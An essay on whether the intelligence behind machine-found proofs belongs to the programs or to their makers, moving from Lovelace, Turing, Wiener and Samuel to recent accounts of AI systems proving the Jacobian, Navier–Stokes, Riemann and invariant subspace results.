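It is more or less true that whatever a program does follows from its input, if "input" covers the program itself, the data and any random numbers. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) quotes a well-known researcher who called the statement that computers do only what people program them to do obviously true, but added that it "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". It doesn't follow that a program can't be more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer must be able to predict what it will do. Someone can write general rules for solving problems without being able to foresee what they will lead to after millions of steps.

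Alan Turing had made much the same reply to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He reported that machines often surprised him. He thought people believed machines could not do so because they assumed that once a mind knows a fact, it knows all the consequences of that fact, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

Halpern is unimpressed by surprise, which he compares to what an audience feels when a magician makes an elephant vanish. Surprise is poor evidence of thought, since dice also surprise people. But Turing's remark about consequences doesn't depend on surprise, and it applies especially to mathematics, where every theorem follows from the axioms. If a result had to go beyond its input to be original, no mathematician would have proved anything original.

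Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" is also ambiguous, as Minsky (1961) makes clear in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He agrees that in a sense a computer does only what people tell it to do, but people who don't know how to solve a problem can still tell it to search a large space of possible solutions. William McCune knew how to order a search for a proof of the Robbins conjecture, but not how to order the proof itself, which the computer took eight days to find.

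The premise that whatever follows from an input belongs to whoever supplied it is even weaker. Early in the twentieth century, Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel gave axioms for set theory from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. By this premise, Zermelo and Fraenkel would own most known theorems, including many that people proved before either of them was born. Someone who wrote a short program that lists every formal proof would have an even stronger claim, because they would have supplied a method of reaching them all.

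A defender of the makers can argue more sensibly that a result belongs to people to the extent that they supplied the *method* of getting it in a reasonable time. This gives McCune a strong claim to EQP's results, because he supplied its whole method, but the claim is weaker for makers who supplied less of their program's method.

### The program that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (May 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that some machines had already surpassed their makers. He rejected what he called the attitude of the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not gone into it. His main example was IBM's checkers programs, which became markedly better than the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

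Wiener explains how such a program learned. It scored each possible move by adding up factors the programmer had chosen, such as pieces won and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. Between games it reviewed past play to find the weights that best matched winning. As a made-up example, suppose one move wins a piece but leaves the player three fewer available moves, while another wins nothing and adds two. With a weight of 4 for a piece and 1 for each available move, these score 4 − 3 = 1 and 2, so the program makes the second move. If reviewing old games raises the weight of a piece to 6, the scores become 3 and 2, and the program takes the piece because of a weight that nobody chose.

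Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program and lost to it, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* that September. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) credits the program, IBM's best-known checkers program, with a win over a former champion of Connecticut. In the extract from Samuel's reply in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from the programmer's by rules. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

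Samuel and Wiener were partly talking about different things, Wiener about ability and Samuel about will. Both could have been right, because a program can play better than its author and still have no intention that the author didn't give it. Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) approved of its statement that machines have no independent will, and called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession".

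Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people also omits the view, held by many philosophers, that human decisions have physical causes and are still real decisions. The researcher in Creative Computing describes people this way, as able to think and create because of the program they inherit and the changes that experience makes to it. On this view, having earlier causes doesn't disqualify a person's ideas, so it would be odd to disqualify a machine's ideas for that reason.

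But Samuel's loss to his checkers program shows less than Wiener claimed, since a pocket calculator also beats its designer at arithmetic. The program's weights are better evidence that the intelligence was its own, because they came from play and not from Samuel. Even this evidence is modest, since Samuel chose the features to be weighed. Wiener himself noted that the programs played the endgame clumsily because they used the same strategy throughout. A good player with few pieces left would have seen that the problem had changed.

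### Pupils, parents and puns

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that crediting a machine's intelligence to its creator is rather like crediting a pupil's discoveries to the teacher. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results "unless he had actually communicated them to his pupil". This condition is a good test of who deserves the credit. A proof that the teacher dictates is still the teacher's when the pupil writes it down, but a pupil who learns induction from the teacher and uses it to prove something new deserves credit for that proof.

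Ned Block needs a similar distinction to defend his own argument. He imagines a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation, and argues that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He raises the objection that the same could be said of any machine people build, and replies that he relies on no such general principle. If people ever make an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by giving it ways of learning and solving problems. The intelligence will then be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked skilfully to produce it.

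Suppose Block's machine answers a remark with a clever pun. Someone on the programming team had imagined that conversation and written the pun, so a colleague could say, "Jones thought of that pun." Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's cleverness, except that the programmers thought of their replies before the judge spoke, while a person on a radio has to hear the question first.

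So one can ask of any impressive output whether somebody had already thought of it. For Otter's proof that ab = ba, the answer is partly yes, because everyone at Argonne knew the theorem, though they didn't need to know how to prove it. Nobody had already thought of the fifteen lines of EQP's proof. A language model that copies a proof from a textbook is like the machine with the pun, but one that proves an open conjecture is not. EQP's proof did not repeat McCune's thoughts the way the pun repeated Jones's, though this doesn't make EQP intelligent.

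Another of Block's examples raises a problem for his view. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out what you would type in reply to any question. He thinks it isn't intelligent, because it only computes trajectories that mimic you doing philosophy. But suppose it copies a mathematician on Monday and by Friday has typed out a new proof, while the mathematician herself spent the week in bed with flu and thought about nothing. The proof doesn't repeat anything she thought. If the computer isn't intelligent either, then a new and difficult proof was found without anyone or anything being intelligent enough to find it. It seems easier to say that Block is wrong about this machine.

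Developers control far more of what goes into a model than parents do of what goes into a child, which is the usual objection to comparing them. But that control doesn't imply that a model's results show its developers' intelligence. If a couple could choose every gene of their daughter and every book she read, she would have good reason to complain about them, but it wouldn't follow that her exam results showed her parents' intelligence.

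### Seventeen contributions to one

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case that the intelligence belongs to the makers. Roitblat says that generative AI suffers from "anthropogenic debt" because people solve most of each problem before the model starts. He lists seventeen things that people contribute, including the training data, the number and types of layers in the network, the training task, the choice of problems, human feedback and the prompt. He credits the machine with one contribution, adjusting its parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each number in the network in the direction that reduces the error.

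The count of seventeen to one does not settle the question, because the items are not the same size. The number of attention heads, a detail of the network's design, is one item, and so is everything the network learns. In a similar list for a mathematician, other people or natural selection would have supplied her genes, the layout of her brain, her language, her schooling, the notation, the journals and her thesis problem, while she would have adjusted the connections between her neurons.

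Roitblat has a better argument, which is that when AI succeeds at an ill-structured problem, it is usually because people first turned it into a well-structured one. A well-structured problem has a definite goal, a definite set of moves and a test for success. Chess is like this, and so is finding a proof in Lean. Climate change isn't, since people disagree about what would count as solving it, and choosing how to frame it is a large part of the work. Roitblat's point applies to much theorem proving. Before a conjecture could be given to Otter as twenty clauses, somebody had to invent the concept of a group, notice that the question was worth asking and choose a way to write it down.

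But putting a problem into a clear form often leaves most of the difficulty in place. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though it was a well-structured problem with a precise statement and an agreed standard of proof.

Roitblat's example of real insight is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. Instead of trying endless arrangements, one can notice that opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat compares this to looking for a diamond in a dark room and deciding to look for the light switch instead. He predicted that current models could repeat such insights from the web but could not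 find them for problems with no known answer. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came the following year. It turned a question about distances into one about number systems, which is hard to describe as anything other than such an insight.

Roitblat also discusses a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues on medical diagnosis, in which a language model working alone did better than doctors who had access to it. The researchers had spent considerable time perfecting the model's prompt, while the doctors wrote their own in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the extra intelligence came from whoever wrote the good prompt. The prompt clearly mattered, but it was general and contained no diagnoses. An expert witness gives a better answer to a barrister who asks exactly the right question than to one who rambles, but the medical knowledge is the witness's in both cases.

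### Rules and trained networks

McCune wrote the rules that EQP followed and could explain the purpose of each. Language model developers instead write a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that nobody chose and nobody can read the way they would read a program. To learn how a model added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers had to trace its internal activity, and they found a method that nobody had programmed.

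Wiener anticipated this in 1960, writing that such programming techniques take away the designer's "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Turing had also said that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who says that results belong to whoever supplied the method, because the builders supplied only a way of getting a method.

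Most of the mathematics in a model's training text comes from Euclid, Riemann and many thousands of others, not from the engineers who built the model. If the intelligence in a proof belonged to the people who supplied the input, those mathematicians would have a larger share of it than the engineers. By the same reasoning, much of the intelligence in the proofs of living mathematicians, who learned from the same books, would belong to their predecessors.

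The fact that people can't read the network's numbers counts against the claim that its method was the builders'. Other evidence is needed to show that the method is intelligent, because a weather simulation can also be too complicated to follow, and nobody thinks it is intelligent.

### A triangle and its mirror image

The first machine proof to start a real argument about authorship was of the *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses. This is the traditional name for a theorem that schoolchildren learn: if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are equal too.

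The usual school proof takes a triangle ABC with AB = AC and draws a line from A to the middle of the base, which divides it into two halves that match. The other proof draws nothing. It compares the triangle ABC with the triangle ACB, which is the same triangle read in the other direction, or its mirror image:

- AB in the one corresponds to AC in the other, and they are equal.
- AC corresponds to AB, and they are equal.
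- The angle between them is A in both.

If two sides of one triangle and the angle between them equal those of another, the triangles are congruent. So the angle at B equals its corresponding angle, the angle at C.

The cybernetician Ross Ashby was delighted by this proof, which he credited to a program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM. He said that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for two thousand years, and thought it settled for good whether a machine could produce something new. Dreyfus found that Pappus of Alexandria had used the same proof in about AD 300. According to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012), the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, imagined Euclid objecting that the proof had "too much of the Irish Bull about it" (an Irish bull is a statement that makes itself absurd).

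The story's bigger mistake was to credit a program with finding the proof. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, explains that Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for proving geometry theorems at a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. Before anyone had written a program, people tried the rules by hand on the *pons asinorum* and were surprised to get Pappus's proof. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a computer invented". Papert says Gelernter never mentioned the theorem. Papert's account is consistent with Minsky's own list of publications, on an MIT page, which refers to his "1956 hand-simulated geometry machine".

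Gelernter wrote a program, starting from Minsky's rules, and by 1960 it had found more than fifty proofs. It worked backwards. To prove that two lengths were equal, it looked for a theorem with that conclusion and made the theorem's conditions its new subgoals. It also had a diagram, stored as coordinates, and dropped any subgoal that was false in it. When it got stuck, it could try adding a line to the diagram.

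One of its theorems, which Papert gives as typical, concerns a four-sided figure ABCD in which BC is parallel to AD. E is the midpoint of the diagonal AC, and F is the midpoint of the diagonal BD. The claim is that the line through E and F cuts the side AB in half. The proof needs an extra line, from C through F to a point K on AD, and then goes as follows:

1. The triangles BFC and DFK match. BF equals DF, the angles at F are opposite each other, and the angles at B and D are equal because BC is parallel to AD.
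2. So CF equals FK, which makes F the midpoint of CK.
3. E is the midpoint of CA. A line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side, so EF is parallel to AK, and therefore to AD.
4. In the triangle ABD, a line through the midpoint of BD parallel to AD must also pass through the midpoint of AB.

People gave this program a great deal, including the diagram, the theorems it could use and the rule for adding lines, but they did not give it the line CK.

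In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter tells the story of the mirror-image proof in the version that credits Gelernter's program. He asks whether the proof was hidden in Gelernter's mind all along and the computer only brought it to the surface. In his view, if the result can easily be traced to a simple mechanism in the program, the program only revealed an idea that was more or less in the programmer's head. If tracing it explains little about why this discovery appeared, we should start to separate the program's "mind" from the programmer's. The program is then the author and the programmer the "meta-author", the author of the author. Hofstadter thought the geometry program's mechanisms were too easy to see for it to count as a geometer. He would have changed his mind if it had kept producing astonishing new proofs, but it didn't.

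This judgement still holds after the story is corrected, and the true version may even be a better example. A person looking at a drawing sees one triangle and has no reason to compare it with itself, but a rule that handles triangles as lists of letters treats ABC and ACB as two things to compare. Once one knows this, the proof is no longer amazing. But it surprised the people at Dartmouth, so they had not thought of the idea beforehand, even though one of them had written the rules and they carried out every step themselves.

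### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned a similar thought into a test. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they complained that Turing's test encourages people to build programs that fool the judge. Their replacement looks at the relation between a system, its output and its designer. A system passes if:

1. it produces some output;
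2. the output is not a hardware fluke, and comes from processes that the system can repeat;
3. the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced it by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. Some of the stories read quite well, but BRUTUS fails the test because its designers knew exactly how it produced them.

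Whether a program passes depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. The builders of a language model can explain in general terms that training on mathematical text made it good at continuing such text, and they can replay every multiplication that led to a given proof. If either is enough, no program could ever pass. If the explanation has to show why the program produced this idea rather than another, large language models probably pass quite often, but some badly documented accounting software might also pass.

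The test also makes a fact about the machine depend on what other people know. Suppose a model passes on Monday, and on Tuesday its builders invent a much better way of reading networks and can explain everything it did. The model would no longer count as creative, though it hadn't changed. Halpern's maxim is that sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology, and people do tend to stop calling something intelligent once they see how it works, but they would hardly stop calling a mathematician intelligent because neuroscience had improved. The Lovelace test works much better as a test of whether the idea was the *designer's*, because designers who can't explain an output even afterwards are unlikely to have had it in mind.

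### Teams of people and machines

The intelligence may not have a single owner. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how sailors on a US Navy ship work out its position near land. Some sight landmarks and call out the bearings, another writes these down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Nobody does the whole calculation, and the chart and instruments do part of it. Hutchins concluded that the team and its tools together have cognitive abilities that no member has alone.

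In 1966, according to Beeson, a user was guiding an interactive prover called SAM towards a known theorem and noticed that one of the equations SAM had derived led straight to the answer to a related open question. Because SAM derived the equation but had no way of telling that it mattered, the most accurate description is that SAM and the user found the answer together.

One can still estimate how much each part of a team contributes by changing one part and keeping the rest. Suppose an expert working with a strong prover solves 40 problems out of 100, and a novice with the same prover solves 35. With a weak prover, the expert solves 5 and the novice 1. Most of the difference then comes from the prover. If the novice had solved only 6 with the strong prover, the expert's guidance would have been essential. The medical study was half of such an experiment, since it varied the prompt but not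 the model.

Such an experiment measures contribution, which is different from intelligence. An astronomer discovers far less with a bad telescope than with a good one, but neither telescope is intelligent. Calling the whole team intelligent doesn't show which members are, because a team can be intelligent when all or only some of its members are. If Hutchins is right about how much the arrangement matters, a team might even be intelligent when none of its members would be alone.

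### Cause, credit and intelligence

Much of the disagreement over whether the intelligence belongs to the machine or to its makers comes from confusing who or what caused the result, who deserves credit for it, and which thing is intelligent.

EQP's proof depended on McCune, Herbert Robbins, the people who found the equation that remained to be derived, the computer and the electricity supply. Those who credit the makers are right that people are among the causes of everything a prover does. But this does not show that the intelligence belongs only to them, since the electricity supply is also among the causes.

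Credit is a matter of reward and responsibility, and people settle it by custom. The Logic Theorist is a good example. Popular Science describes it as the one working program at the same Dartmouth meeting where Minsky proposed his rules. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. The theorem is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history that draws on interviews with Newell and Simon, reports that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined an article on the proof that listed the Logic Theorist as co-author.

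The reason usually given for the journal's rejection is that a new proof of such an elementary theorem was not worth publishing, which would have applied to a human author as well. If so, the journal never ruled on whether a program could be an author, though people often tell the story that way. Its judgment of the theorem was also reasonable. Dreyfus notes that a program by Hao Wang soon proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, without any of the rules of thumb that were supposed to make the Logic Theorist resemble a human thinker.

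Beeson remarks that people seem reluctant to rename the Robbins conjecture "EQP's theorem". This is weak evidence of prejudice, because mathematicians often keep the name of whoever asked the question, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem after Andrew Wiles proved it. A program also has no career to advance and no use for a prize, which is good reason to credit people whether or not the program is intelligent.

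Deciding who is to blame for a machine's actions also doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent. Halpern argues in The American Scholar that if a military robot kills the wrong person, the responsibility lies with the programmer or with the commander who sent it, and never with the robot. That could be true even of an intelligent robot, just as a dog's owner pays when the dog bites the postman, even though the dog was the one that saw him coming.

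Whether something is intelligent depends on what it can do and how it does it. The machine and its makers could both be intelligent, since crediting one does not mean crediting the other less. Training a system that proves hard theorems takes great intelligence, whether or not the system is itself intelligent.

A piece of work can serve one person's goals and still come from another's intelligence. Wiener mentions wealthy Romans who owned Greek philosophers cleverer than themselves. The philosopher worked for his master's goals, and the master no doubt took the credit, but the intelligence was the philosopher's. The argument against provers rests on the mistaken assumption that the intelligence in a piece of work belongs to whoever has the goals it serves.

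## Who did what in the AI proofs of 2026

The claim that researchers supply the intelligence is easier to test if one asks which part of the work they did. A mathematical result usually involves six kinds of work:

1. *Choosing the problem*, or deciding that a question deserves the effort.
2. *Supplying earlier ideas*, such as the theorems and methods that the work starts from.
3. *Choosing the approach*, for instance by looking for a counterexample instead of a proof.
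4. *Finding the argument* itself.
5. *Checking it*.
6. *Explaining its importance*, including why the argument works and where else it might lead.

It is easy to say who did what in the proof of the Robbins problem. People did nearly everything except find the argument, which EQP found by following William McCune's rules. It is harder to say for the famous results of 2026, partly because most of the information comes from the companies and people who produced them.

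### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point and uses polynomials to calculate the coordinates of a new point. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

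Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on X during the football World Cup final in July 2026. It was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three.

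Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem to him. Much less is known about what happened next. Alpöge thanked "fable", meaning Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, for working during the match, which suggests that Claude ran by itself for at least part of the time. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that this was not a one-line prompt and that such a search takes real insight. But Naskręcki was still waiting for Alpöge's full write-up, so it is unclear how much he knew about the prompting. When a user showed Fable the proof, it replied that the "fable" in the credit was the same model family in a different conversation, which it had no memory of.

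Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was unimpressed, because there are a lot of polynomials and machines are good at checking them. But no machine could check them all. Even if the three polynomials have degree at most 5 and every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁶⁸ possible maps, or about 10⁸⁰. Alpöge or Claude must have found a way to narrow the search, but we can't tell which from Alpöge's post or Naskręcki's remark. Aaron Lou of OpenAI said that an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. If so, the search didn't depend on Alpöge's guidance, although "on its own" could still include a lot of prompting by someone else.

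Anyone can check the counterexample by working out the determinant by hand and substituting the three points, and a Lean check existed by the next morning. Explaining the result was harder. "One can check out that it's correct," Mathew told Roytburg, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Alpöge thought he saw a hint of a positive theorem in the counterexample. Alexis Gallagher, a developer, used GPT-5.6 to extend the counterexample to an infinite family, which nobody had checked when The Next Web reported it.

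### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can break down in finite time, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Its core speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. A simpler case shows how this is possible. If a round region of fluid shrinks to half its width and doubles its speed, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume quadruples, so its total energy halves.

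The basic approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a single solution that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force was rough.

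Infinitely many smooth functions can easily add up to a rough one. Suppose each wave in a series is half as high as the one before and has four times as many ripples. The total height stays finite, but each wave is twice as steep as the last, and the sum is jagged everywhere. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa needed to build their cascade so that the force stayed smooth, and the AI systems added this step.

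The European Mathematical Society (2026) also credits Fan Zheng with the earlier strategy. It notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

OpenAI's staff did a good deal of steering, by the company's own account. On 1 September they heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had fallen. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The staff set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others, and then intervened in several ways:

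- They gave some groups of agents the official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem in which flows always stay smooth, and gave other groups the versions in which flows can break down.
- They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, proving that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force at all.
- The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
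- They had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group, and they used these to prompt the groups again, including the one that found the proof.

That last group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, roughly as much text as a million novels. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

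The staff's part resembles running a large research institute. They assigned the work, noticed which project was going well and kept the groups informed of one another's progress. This is skilled work, and the agents might have failed without it. But OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so if its account is right, the mathematical ideas in those prompts were not the staff's.

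People also had to judge what the theorem was worth. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force because they assumed the force would make no difference. OpenAI's agents solved the problem as the Clay Institute had stated it, but it isn't clear whether their method works without the force, so some mathematicians may regard the solution as a loophole.

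### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year. They used models from several companies, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a proof, verified in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They published it shortly before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI announced its own result.

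Buckmaster alleges that news of their progress reached OpenAI, which then concentrated on forcing, the part of the problem that others had neglected. By his account, as reported in Scientific American, OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result that would acknowledge its model's role, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team, wanted to leave Alpöge out. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had been trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He says OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

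OpenAI agrees that a rumour about the two men started its effort. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the men's work before publication. It also acknowledges that they were first on the Euler equations with a force. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck said in a briefing covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

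OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system. Both statements can be true because the project had lasted much longer than two months, but the second covers the most important period, since the pair's breakthrough came in August.

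On either account, the approach came from people. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The dispute matters more for the final step. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already worked out how to keep the force smooth in the Euler equations, so if their method had somehow reached OpenAI's model, its agents would have discovered less. Even then, much of the credit would shift to other AI models rather than to people. Buckmaster said that a language model generated the first version of the Euler proof, which he called "the most horrendous I have ever read".

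### The Riemann hypothesis

Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which keeps the number of primes up to any point as close as possible to its predicted value. The proof of November 2026 also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe primes sorted by their remainder after division by a given number. For example, 5, 13 and 17 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, while 3, 7 and 11 leave 3.

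According to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note, which he opened by saying that he believes he discovered the proof working with Claude. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, they congratulated Alpöge and didn't mention Claude. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Claude as a tool that helped him. Rubinstein (2026) names them both in the title *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. None of these descriptions shows whether Alpöge or Claude thought of the method.

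The size of the proof shows that a machine wrote nearly all of it. Someone who wrote a thousand lines of Lean every day would need more than 46 years to produce 17 million. The main idea could still have been Alpöge's, with Claude filling in the details, or Claude's, with Alpöge recognising that it was promising. The source of the ideas is better documented for the earlier result on the zeros of the zeta function, since Jarred Sumner, who set the task, was not a mathematician and mostly offered encouragement.

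Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check on all 175,187 files using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work being checked was also Claude's, but Claude Code only ran the check. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel determined whether the steps were valid.

Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, made without AI, appeared on the same day. Hadari and Koberda mention that the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it and later reported that readers had used AI to identify possible problems in it.

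Rubinstein has also begun to explain the Alpöge–Claude proof in a guide he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, two days after the announcement. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes and two other estimates that follow from published theorems. It outlines the proof in classical terms but does not yet prove the upper bound, which is the central inequality, in those terms. For that bound it still relies on thirteen unproved assumptions, and it takes some other facts from the Lean code.

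### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator maps vectors to vectors in a way that respects addition and scaling. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator maps some line into itself. This lets mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler pieces. The invariant subspace problem is a similar question about Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. Does every bounded operator (one that can't stretch vectors by arbitrarily large factors) map some closed subspace, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space, into itself?

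An operator on infinite lists of numbers shows why this was plausible. It moves every number one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. No line stays in place, but a list that begins with 0 still begins with 0 afterward, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Claude built an operator with no such subspace.

On 2 December, Anthropic released a paper, signed by Claude, that claimed a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an internal Claude model produced the paper and the Lean proof, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation. These credits are clearer than those for the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't show who chose the problem or what instructions the model had.

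Per Enflo and Charles Read came close in the 1980s, when they built operators with no invariant subspace in Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that need not have angles. It is unclear how much Claude's construction draws on theirs. In 2023 Enflo posted a preprint arguing that an invariant subspace always exists in Hilbert spaces, but Claude's theorem contradicts this.

Go Check Yourself, a website that audits solutions to open problems, rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three kernels. The proof is 3,753 lines long, about 1/4,500 the length of the Riemann proof. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces. As a further test, they removed the condition that the subspace be closed. Lean rejected the proof, as it should, because an invariant subspace is easy to find without that condition. One can take any nonzero vector,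 apply the operator to it repeatedly, and collect all finite combinations of the results.

The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction within days.

### The four cases compared

| Stage | Jacobian conjecture | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Mathew and Alpöge | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | Presumably Alpöge | Unclear |
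| Supplying earlier ideas | Unclear | Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and others | Published number theory, in part | Possibly Enflo and Read |
| Choosing the approach | Unclear | Staff and agents, after a published strategy | Unclear | Unclear |
| Finding the argument | Alpöge and Claude, in unknown shares | OpenAI's agents | Alpöge and Claude, in unknown shares | Claude |
| Checking it | People and Lean | GPT-6 Astra and Lean | Volunteers, several kernels | Anthropic staff, outside auditors, several kernels |
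| Explaining its importance | Mathematicians, barely begun | Mathematicians, in progress | Rubinstein with three AI systems, unfinished | Anthropic staff and Badea |

People contributed most at the beginning and the end. Mathematicians had already posed every problem and made it famous. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that it takes a brilliant mathematician to come up with the right question, and that machines' attempts to do so were "abysmal". But picking a famous problem takes much less brilliance. OpenAI hardly had to choose, since it had its model try all the open Millennium problems at once.

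Most of the people who supplied the questions and earlier ideas were not the builders and directors whom the argument against provers credits. Keller and Riemann died long before Claude existed, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa neither built nor ran OpenAI's system.

The Navier–Stokes case is also the best evidence that people no longer have to find the argument. OpenAI describes in some detail what its staff did, and none of it amounts to finding a way to keep the force smooth. The invariant subspace paper gives less detail but supports the same conclusion. If the researchers supplied *all* the intelligence, the published accounts must leave out their main contribution. This is possible, but the companies' staff would then be giving away credit for some of the best mathematics of the century.

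A company that sells AI has a motive to overstate its model's role in a proof, since a proof that the model found alone is a better advertisement than one that the company's mathematicians found with the model's help. This is a good reason to be careful about who gets credit for the work on both Navier–Stokes and the invariant subspace problem.

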